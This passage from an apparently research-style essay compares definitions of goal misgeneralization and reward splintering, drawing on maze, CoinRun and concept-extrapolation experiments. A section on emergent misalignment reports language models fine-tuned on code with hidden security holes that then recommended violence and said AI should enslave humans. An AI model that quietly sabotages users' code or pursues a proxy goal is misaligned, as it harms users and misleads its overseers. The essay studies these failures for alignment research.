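The policy passes as an agent if p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its paths.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were to reach one square or another, and a device could sense only what kind of cell was in front of it. They compared four kinds of path:

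| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is where it was in training, and the policy goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| The goal has moved, and the policy goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| The start has moved, and the policy wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Start and goal have both moved, and the policy finds the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

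The second row shows goal misgeneralization. Its two logarithms differ by 15.9, so the path is about eight million times more probable for an agent than for a device. The third row shows a capability failure. This policy has memorised one route and moves randomly until it happens to cross that route. Here the device explanation is about 14 times more probable.

The policy in the last row does exactly what its designers want, and it also scores 0.9999. The score therefore measures only whether a policy is pursuing some goal. We need the test reward to determine whether that goal is the wrong one.

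The researchers scripted these paths to imitate each kind of behaviour rather than recording them from trained networks, so the table shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. They admit that in a richer environment it is hard to choose sensible prior weights for goals, and the sums soon become too large to compute. So for their video games, they showed only that a plausible proxy goal fits the agent's behaviour.

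### Could the system have done the right thing?

Shah and colleagues add the condition that, in the new situation, the system must be capable of pursuing the intended goal, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. A system is capable of a task if people could tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could train a system from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want anything.

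The extra condition can change whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Suppose a mouse in a maze game has always found cheese in the top right corner, and nothing in its network responds to cheese. When the cheese moves, the mouse still runs to that corner. It gets little reward and behaves like an agent, so it meets Langosco and colleagues' conditions. But if teaching it to fetch cheese would take as long as training a new mouse, Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

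Their main example is an agent in a three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It gains reward for each correct visit, loses reward for each wrong one, and can see the reward it has just received. During training, a partner who knew the correct order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. An "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere then took the partner's place. The agent kept following it, even though it could see its reward falling, and did far worse than if it had moved at random.

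Shah and colleagues also tested the same agent with its view flipped upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and lost very little reward. The agent that followed the anti-expert could still steer round obstacles and keep up with its partner, so it collected one penalty after another.

This definition doesn't require reinforcement learning, or even a neural network. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that books flights for Alice. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights that explain her past choices. Alice once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Another time she chose a non-stop night flight costing 8 over a one-stop night flight costing 5 and a one-stop day flight costing 7.

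Alice's real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for flying at night, so she dislikes all three. The assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2. These weights also explain both choices, because Alice picked the only non-stop flight each time. Now suppose she can choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 3 and a night flight that costs 9. Her own weights give them −3 and −12. The assistant's weights give them 3 and 11, so it books the expensive night flight. Changing its weights would correct this, so the assistant is capable of the intended goal and meets the definition.

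The assistant could not learn to prefer, say, flights with vegetarian meals in this way, because it has no feature for meals. If Alice wanted such flights, the assistant's mistakes would be capability failures. Armstrong's factory AI is in the same position while it can see only colour. The human may have meant to reward cubes, but no quick adjustment would let the AI count them. Splintering often involves a feature that the human or the AI lacked during training. Whether the resulting mistake is goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition then depends on whether the AI has acquired the feature by the time it makes the mistake.

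### When one level in a hundred is not enough

In these examples, the training data never distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study what happens when the training data occasionally distinguish them. They call each possible version of an environment a level and classify levels by comparing a true goal with a proxy goal.

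A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a true return more than a fixed amount, C, below the best possible. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, but a maze where the cheese lies on the only path to the corner is an exception.

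A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is an increase in the share of distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. The shift is dangerous when α is tiny and β is close to 1.

Their first theorem concerns standard reinforcement learning, which tries to maximise the average return over the training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always runs to the corner loses nothing in the other 99 per cent, and it can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most

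0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

Real training never finds an exactly optimal policy. If it accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average return, it can accept the corner-runner. If 90 per cent of the deployment levels are distinguishing and the corner-runner loses more than 0.5 in each, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.45. The theorem shows that training can accept such a policy, but whether it does depends on which policies the learning algorithm tends to find first.

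The second theorem concerns a different aim, minimax expected regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the policy's own return. An adversary chooses levels to maximize this regret, and training is meant to find the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. The corner-runner does terribly by this standard, because the adversary can give it nothing but mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, which raises its regret from 0.01 to above 0.5.

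The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. If training gets within 0.01 of that ideal, regret is at most 0.01 for any mixture of levels the adversary could choose, including the mixture in deployment. (If the policy can't see everything about its level, a weaker guarantee holds.) The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, so it would not help with a situation that nobody had included in the space of levels.

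Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three maze games. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests, in which a mouse collects keys to open chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from none to all, then tested each agent on distinguishing levels.

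With standard training, agents misgeneralized in the corner game and in Keys and Chests until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished the two goals. In the dish game, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. So an agent may still learn the wrong goal even when the two goals conflict in one training level out of every 50.

The regret-based methods store levels where the agent's regret seems high and train on them repeatedly. In the corner game, all of them produced agents that fetched the cheese when only 1 per cent of the original levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also makes random edits to stored levels. When the researchers gave it the best achievable return for each level, it worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels they tried above zero, down to one in 100,000.

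In practice nobody knows the best achievable return. When the same method estimated it from the highest return so far, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests, because agents rarely got a high return by luck in the levels that mattered. The methods also had trouble when no training level was distinguishing, since most of them can only repeat or adjust earlier levels. A version that could edit non-distinguishing levels into distinguishing ones avoided misgeneralization even then.

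All of this assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. It is reliable in the maze games because the program gives a point for reaching the cheese wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Their adversary could show the factory AI a thousand red furred cubes, but a person would still have to decide the correct reward for each one.

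Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a case where human feedback can't distinguish the intended behaviour from another. An AI learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer checks its answers, making no mistakes on the training examples. The AI may learn to say whether the code is correct, or it may learn to say what the engineer would conclude. These differ only for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, so the engineer can't give correct feedback about that code. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer. Searching for high regret doesn't solve this problem, because the engineer's feedback would show no regret on code with those bugs.

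### Proxy goals and refactorings

In the corner game, a proxy goal resembles a second refactoring of the training reward. "A point for reaching the cheese" and "a point for reaching the corner" are both simple, and they give the same reward in every maze where the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, they give different rewards. In Armstrong's terms, the training reward has two natural refactorings and has splintered. The anti-expert also fits this description. When the agent trained with a partner, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "visit the spheres that your partner visits" earned the same reward.

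Two goals that fit an agent's early experience can also start to call for different actions as the agent becomes more skilled. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees on a grid, where new trees appear more slowly when few are left. While the agent was clumsy, it couldn't chop fast enough to do harm, so its experience fitted both "chop trees as fast as possible" and "chop trees sustainably". When it got better, it cleared nearly every tree and then got almost no reward for a long time. It eventually learned to leave some standing, because it was still learning from its rewards. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they had all gone, the agent never recovered. This resembles Armstrong's example of an AI that splinters its own reward by learning to change the writing on pictures.

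However, a refactoring has to give the same rewards as the original, while a proxy goal only has to lead to much the same behaviour. Alice's first choice scores −10 under her weights and 9 under the assistant's, so the assistant's scores are not a refactoring of hers, although both lead to the same bookings in training. A proxy goal that doubled every reward in the maze game would not be a refactoring either, even though it would never change what the mouse did.

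Conversely, two refactorings can give different rewards without affecting the AI's behaviour. Suppose the ten red furred cubes are locked in a glass case, so the AI can't affect them. "Count red" then gives ten more points than "count smooth" whatever the AI does. Under the 2020 definition, the AI's reward has splintered. But the same actions maximize both rewards, so the AI can't misgeneralize, and Armstrong's later measure of splintering is zero. That measure is therefore closer than the 2020 definition to Abdel Sadek and colleagues' classification of levels.

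Neither idea lets us predict which of two goals a learner will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, so colour and shape always went together in training. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape.

In a larger experiment, agents usually chose objects by shape rather than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. For example, an agent that had learned to find a red cross might have to choose between a red ring and a blue cross. Of all the features,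 agents favoured crosses most and the colour black least. An agent's preference for its first object often survived a second stage of training on another, and reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences considerably.

Training hadn't determined how the agents should rank these objects, so they might have chosen erratically. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent, where a bigger gap between two objects' scores meant the agent would choose the higher-scoring one more reliably. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of those pairs, while guessing would be right for about half. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences about cases their training reward didn't cover.

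Splintering is limited as a way to predict failures because its definition treats "go to red things" and "go to crosses" as equally natural refactorings, while the networks clearly favored one of them. Armstrong's measure of simplicity could predict which goal a learner was likely to pick up only if it matched the learner's own biases.

### When the training data already settle the matter

Two of the best-known examples of goal misgeneralization differ from splintering. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. If a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. A sensible agent collects shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

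The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes and tested them on 200-step episodes. Monsters were nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so these agents learned to focus on shields. In the longer episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes correctly switched to apples.

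Shah and colleagues point out that the short episodes contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The agents ate some apples and got a point for each, but never got a point for picking up a shield. "A point for each shield" is therefore not even approximately a refactoring of the training reward. The reward has one natural reading, which applies just as well after the monsters have gone, so it hasn't splintered. The agents misgeneralized because a policy that overvalues shields does well enough in 25 steps.

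Langosco and colleagues' original version of Keys and Chests is similar. The agent got a reward only when it opened a chest, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the row of collected keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen.

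Suppose a training maze has five keys and ten chests. An agent that uses every key scores 5 whether we count keys collected or chests opened, but an agent that collects all five keys and never opens a chest scores 5 for keys and 0 for chests. Any agent that delayed opening a chest during training would have seen that keys alone earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent pursued keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests, which made the proxy goal easier to learn.

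Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results with standard training are even clearer, because the agents misgeneralized a reward that was no longer ambiguous. A careful reasoner would need only one maze with the cheese away from the corner to rule out "a point for reaching the corner". The agents needed about 10 per cent of the mazes to be like this, so they still misgeneralized when the share was between 1 and 10 per cent.

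Armstrong could reply that the agent's own concept splintered instead. The agents in Monster Gridworld learned about shields when monsters were around, so "worth picking up" and "useful against monsters" went together in their experience and separated later. This reply would fit his distinction between the AI's version of a reward and the human's. But it abandons the test of agreement with the training reward, which made his definition fairly exact. We would also need a way to find out what concept the agent had. If we infer the concept because the agent kept picking up shields, we are using the failure itself as evidence of what caused it.

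Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization is closer to splintering on this point. It requires the agent to be optimal for the training objective on every training distribution but, on new distributions, to be optimal for some other goal and very bad at the original one. An agent that ran past cheese in 1 per cent of its training mazes would not be optimal in training, so it would not meet the definition. Their impossibility result for goal misgeneralization in general likewise assumes that the two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training. This strict definition excludes examples that everyone else in the field treats as standard.

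### No agent, or no right answer

A reward can splinter without leading to goal misgeneralization. The factory AI might stop and ask about the furred cubes, or it might drop things at random when it sees one. It is not competently pursuing the wrong goal in either case.

It is harder to decide whether image classifiers show goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues describe one whose training pictures of wolves all contained snow, and which learned to label any picture with snow as a wolf. They think we can interpret its goal as detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because a wrong goal is difficult to distinguish from a lack of ability in such systems. A classifier that labels a husky in the snow as a wolf might be a good detector of snow or a bad detector of wolves. The label "wolf" has splintered under either description, because "wolf" and "snow" fitted the same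 training pictures.

Goal misgeneralization also requires the intended goal to still have a meaning in the new situation. Each definition refers to that goal: Langosco and colleagues require a test reward, Shah and colleagues ask whether the behaviour is consistent with the intended goal, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare returns under the true goal. In the yellow gem example, Langosco and colleagues say that the mouse misgeneralized *if* its designers meant it to collect lines rather than gems. If the designers had never considered this, there would be no correct choice, so the mouse would not have misgeneralized. Most of the choices that Brown and Young gave their agents also have no correct answer.

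For the same reason, Homer's AI for increasing honour can't misgeneralize, at least until someone decides what honour now means. If it did something dishonourable under every reading of the word, we could say that it had the wrong goal. But if it promotes reputation at the expense of integrity, there is no test reward by which to judge that it has failed.

Friedl and colleagues also assume in their formal model that the agent and the real world have the same set of variables. This excludes cases where the agent has a concept that corresponds to nothing real, or lacks one for something real. They say that without this assumption the problem may be hard even to define, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable missing from the agent's model. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent is in that position after it learns quantum physics.

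The cases compare as follows. "Open" means that the training rewards fitted both goals.

| Case | Training left both goals open | New situation has a right answer | Goal misgeneralization | Reward splintering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the anti-expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The mouse runs to the corner after training only with cheese there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent collects useless shields | No | Yes | Yes | No |
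| The agent collects useless keys | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The mouse chooses the yellow gem | Yes | Only if the designers had a preference | Only if they wanted lines | Yes |
| The factory AI asks about furred cubes | Yes | Yes, if the human knows | No | Yes |
| Homer's AI increases reputation | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Armstrong says that goal misgeneralization happens when an AI's concepts start to splinter. This is true of the first two rows, but the shields and the keys are counterexamples to it as a general claim about rewards.

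### Insecure code

Language models provide a more puzzling example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for help with code, each with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. When asked ordinary questions unrelated to code, it also began to recommend violence, praise Nazi ideology and declare that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of these questions, while the original model never did. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate rose to about 50 per cent.

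Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. To find its cause, they ran controls. Models trained on secure code didn't show it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the answers mattered, not just the code.

That control is easy to describe in terms of splintering. An assistant that quietly puts security holes in a user's program fits both "write insecure code" and "harm the user". When the user has asked for insecure code, only the first description fits. On this reading, the second set of examples already separates features that the first set leaves together. But this description comes after the fact, and *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to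 predict the result.

Anna and Ed, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, showed that models can learn the narrow solution. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and added a penalty whenever a model's answers in other domains drifted from its original ones. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the broad solution is nevertheless more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a better-behaved solution by changing only the learning schedule, but found no strong example that fitted the training data equally well.

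The penalty works much like the distinguishing levels used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Bad medical advice is an example of both "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice", so training only on medical questions gives the model no signal against the second. Questions from other domains provide that signal, because the original model's answers are the standard there.

Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on the definition and on what we take the intended goal to be. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't apply directly, since the fine-tuning used example answers instead of rewards, and a reply to one question is hardly a path towards a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition can cover language models. One of their examples is DeepMind's model Gopher, which was given ten sums that each contained two unknown numbers. When then given 6 + 2, it responded with a question about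 what 6 was. Gopher generated questions competently and consistently. The insecure-code model meets the first of their conditions, because it could presumably still give harmless answers, as it did four times out of five. But with so many harmless answers, it is hard to find another goal that the model pursues well, and harming users doesn't fit.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of a shift fits better if we suppose that the true goal is to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. All the coding tasks are then non-distinguishing, and everyday questions are distinguishing. But we supplied this goal ourselves, and if the true goal is instead to help users, the training examples were wrong.

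Betley and colleagues think emergent misalignment is a different kind of failure from goal misgeneralization, because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't aim at any goal. Other researchers loosely group the two together. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, lists both as kinds of unintended misgeneralization.

Experiments on the causes of emergent misalignment don't yet settle how much of a goal these models have. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and act something like a character the model can adopt. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much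 as 45.4 per cent. A model that has adopted a harmful character may have a single wrong goal.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes this explanation. It measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another. Similarity also mattered when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on number sequences full of figures such as 666. Those models misbehaved most when a question had the same format as the sequences. If similarity explains most of the effect, the model has extended a learned habit to similar questions, which is closer to an ordinary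 failure under distribution shift than to the competent pursuit of a goal.

The 20 per cent rate comes from eight questions that Betley's group selected. On 48 questions that the group had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to superficial properties of the data. For example, the models' apparent rapid recovery when given a few good examples depended largely on differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight models and thirteen datasets, shows that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. To decide whether a model is pursuing a proxy goal, we would have to know whether its bad answers have a common aim, which an overall rate doesn't show.

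## The CoinRun experiments

CoinRun is the most closely studied case that counts as both goal misgeneralization and reward splintering. Several groups have trained agents on the game and examined their networks' internals. Armstrong's company also chose it to test a remedy based on concept extrapolation.

### The moved coin

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles such as lava and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so there is an endless supply of new ones. Cobbe's group wanted to know whether agents that had learned some levels could play others, and for that purpose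 it didn't matter that the coin was always in the same place.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

A character that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that couldn't see coins would miss the coin. Their agents missed it slightly less often, so the coin may have attracted them a little. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. When they made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so any attraction was weak.

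Both groups found that more varied training fixed most of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often in testing. A reader of *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early write-up of the experiment, put the drop in misgeneralization at about a factor of three. Agents needed more variety in the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where standard training kept failing until about 10 per cent of levels separated the two goals.

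Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the rightmost 20 per cent. The coin was 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the way along, so it was short of the end in about two thirds of the levels. The resulting agents fetched coins from anywhere in a level, including the left four fifths, where they had never seen one. They still had the right goal in those tests, despite a large distribution shift.

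### Coin, wall or right?

The agents' behaviour fits another proxy goal besides "go right". In training the coin was next to a wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues ran two tests to find out.

The agents' network had two outputs, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The learning algorithm used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. After training, the agents played using only the actor.

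The researchers first tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

In the second test they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had favored the same position, the character would have stopped there or come back. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

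Three goals fit the training levels equally well: getting the coin, touching the wall and moving right. The reward program rewarded getting the coin, the critic's estimates tracked touching the wall, and the actor moved right. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that the actor learned to move right because that is such a simple rule for choosing actions.

Researchers have also studied how the network represents the coin, and their results don't fully agree. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI studied an agent trained on the ordinary game. They found an internal feature that seemed to detect coins, and their method showed the coin raising the critic's estimate. jbkjr and Langosco later put the same agent in levels with a moved coin, and it ran past the coin just as their own agent had. The coin now generally had no positive effect on the estimate. Several internal features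 responded to coins, but some responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground, so how the network detected a coin may have depended on the coin's surroundings. Hilton replied that the agent was clearly best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He also pointed out that OpenAI had trained it on a slightly different version of the game, so the moved coin wasn't the only thing new to it.

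Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues later came closer to concluding that the network didn't represent the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), they let an agent with ordinary training ask an expert for its next move whenever it was unsure. The expert was a second agent trained with randomly placed coins. If the first agent's network had registered a coin in the middle of a level as unusual, its uncertainty should have risen there. But the agent rarely asked for help near the coin. It mostly asked at the far right wall, when it had already run past the coin and the level hadn't ended. Asking at random moments worked much better than asking when the agent was unsure of its next action.

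Trinh and colleagues then trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. One helper received the screen image and called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the activity in the second-to-last layer of the first agent's network. It called 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges, where the test levels often had coins. This suggests that the layer carried information about ledges but not about coins.

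The evidence is indirect, because the helper learned to win levels, not to detect coins, and it may have overlooked a faint signal. A more direct test would train a classifier to tell from that layer alone whether a coin is on the screen. Still, the result makes sense, because when the coin is always at the right-hand end, a network that recognises the end gains almost nothing by also recognising the coin. Brown and Young found something similar in agents trained in two stages. If the second goal object shared a feature with the first, the agents learned to value its other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

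Some agents of this kind do represent the intended object. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* builds on earlier work that found "cheese channels" in the network of a maze-solving agent. Researchers could change where the agent went by switching off selected channels. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined another maze agent, which was biased towards the top right corner, and found that its network represented walls and paths. So we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent that runs past its target has a concept of it.

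### Two candidate rewards and one question

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong and colleagues used the game to test their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE. They first trained a standard agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues. The ACE agent began with the ordinary levels too, and then went through these steps:

1. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward there.
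2. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. Each example contained the last two frames, to show how the character was moving, and a grey bar whose shade indicated the latest action.
3. ACE produced two candidate reward functions. Both fitted the training rewards, but one was high at the right-hand end and the other was high at the coin.
4. A human looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right one. This is a single bit of information.
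5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the human's choice and maximised the average of the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues also included a policy that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, to measure how many coins an agent would collect by accident. They tested the trained agents on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins.

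| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the policy of always moving right by only 3.63 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausibly did better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and took the coin.

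In another level, the coin was in front of some monsters. The standard agent stayed on the left, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin and so avoided the monsters. Such examples are better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages, because an agent that had only got better at running right would have no reason to turn round.

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues called the ACE algorithm proprietary, and its method for arriving at two candidates was not public. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) have since published a version for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers about images or text, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. This version may differ from the one used in CoinRun, but it shows how such a method can work.

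The method trains two classifiers, A and B, to fit the same labelled examples but disagree about a few unlabelled examples from the new environment. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled images, and the user assumes that the two concepts differ on at least 100 of them. The method looks for the 50 images with the highest probability that A outputs yes and B outputs no, and the 50 with the highest probability of the reverse.

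An image might show the character touching a coin in the middle of a level. If A gives a probability of 0.7 that this earns a reward and B gives 0.4, the probability that A predicts a reward and B does not is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If 0.42 is high enough to put the image in the first group of 50, training pushes A's output towards 1 and B's towards 0. Over many rounds, a small initial difference can grow until A responds to coins and B to position. Training does not push the classifiers to disagree about images outside the two groups.

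Daniels and colleagues tested assumed disagreement rates of 10 and 50 per cent on six image and text datasets. The 50 per cent setting did poorly when the concepts disagreed less often than that. The 10 per cent setting beat the rival methods when the concepts disagreed 10 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell as disagreement became more common. Users of the method therefore have to guess how often the concepts will disagree, or infer it from the unlabelled data.

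### How much did ACE fix?

Armstrong and colleagues describe the ACE agent's result as more than a fourfold improvement because it beat the policy of always moving right by 16.20 percentage points, while the standard agent beat that policy by 3.63. The ratio is large partly because the standard agent's lead was so small. The ACE agent missed 28.30 per cent of the coins and the standard agent missed 40.87 per cent, a reduction of just under a third.

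Some of those misses may have nothing to do with the agent's goal. An agent that falls into lava on its way to the coin fails through lack of skill, and the coin rate doesn't separate such deaths from cases where the agent ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues counted an episode as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end, which is one reason the two groups' scores can't be compared directly. A comparison with an agent trained on randomly placed coins with the true reward would have helped. If that agent had also scored only 72 per cent after similar training, ACE would have removed nearly all the misgeneralization.

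The comparison with the standard agent isn't quite fair either. The ACE agent practised for 100,000 time steps on the kind of level used in the test, and the standard agent didn't. A fairer control would give the standard agent the same practice, with a reward for reaching the right-hand end. If the prudent agent had the same practice, it comes closest to such a control. The ACE agent beat it by 6.28 points, and that gap would then measure the value of the human's answer.

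The choice of baseline affects how impressive the results look. Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023) described the weakest agent as one that performs random actions. It actually always moved right, which is a good strategy in a game where the rewards are on the right. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) tested a policy that did act at random. With the coin in its usual place, this policy scored 3.28 out of 10 on new levels of CoinRun's easy mode, so it got the coin about a third of the time.

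Keshari also found that how an agent chooses actions from its network's output can matter as much as its training. The same CoinRun networks scored 5.72 when they sampled each action from their learned probabilities and 3.57 when they always took the most probable action. Those networks had trained for only 8 million steps, and the difference should shrink as a policy puts more of its probability on a single action. But 2.15 points out of 10 is a larger gap than the 12.57 percentage points between the standard agent and the ACE agent, and Armstrong and colleagues don't state which rule they used.

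The experiment shows that an agent can find both readings of its training reward without being told what they are, and that very little human help is then needed to choose between them. The agent got the separated features from 50 exploratory levels, and Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many. The method also relied on somebody who knew the answer. In CoinRun, anyone can see which of the two images shows the coin. The experiment did not test whether ACE would work where people disagree or don't know the answer.

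### Whose model splintered?

CoinRun is easy to describe in Armstrong's formalism, with F containing two true-or-false features, "at coin" and "at right end". In the training environments E, the two features always have the same value, so Q gives each a probability of 1 when the other is true. The test levels add the two combinations in which only one is true.

| Situation | In training? | R: get the coin | R': reach the right end |
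|---|---|---|---|
| Neither at the coin nor at the right end | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| At the coin and at the right end | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| At the coin only | No | 1 | 0 |
| At the right end only | No | 0 | 1 |

R and R' are both refactorings of the training reward and are equally simple in terms of these features, but they differ in the last two rows, so the reward has splintered by the 2020 definition. Adding a third feature, "at wall", would give a third refactoring, which differs from "keep moving right" only when the wall is permeable. Two features, which a person had to choose, were enough for levels with ordinary walls.

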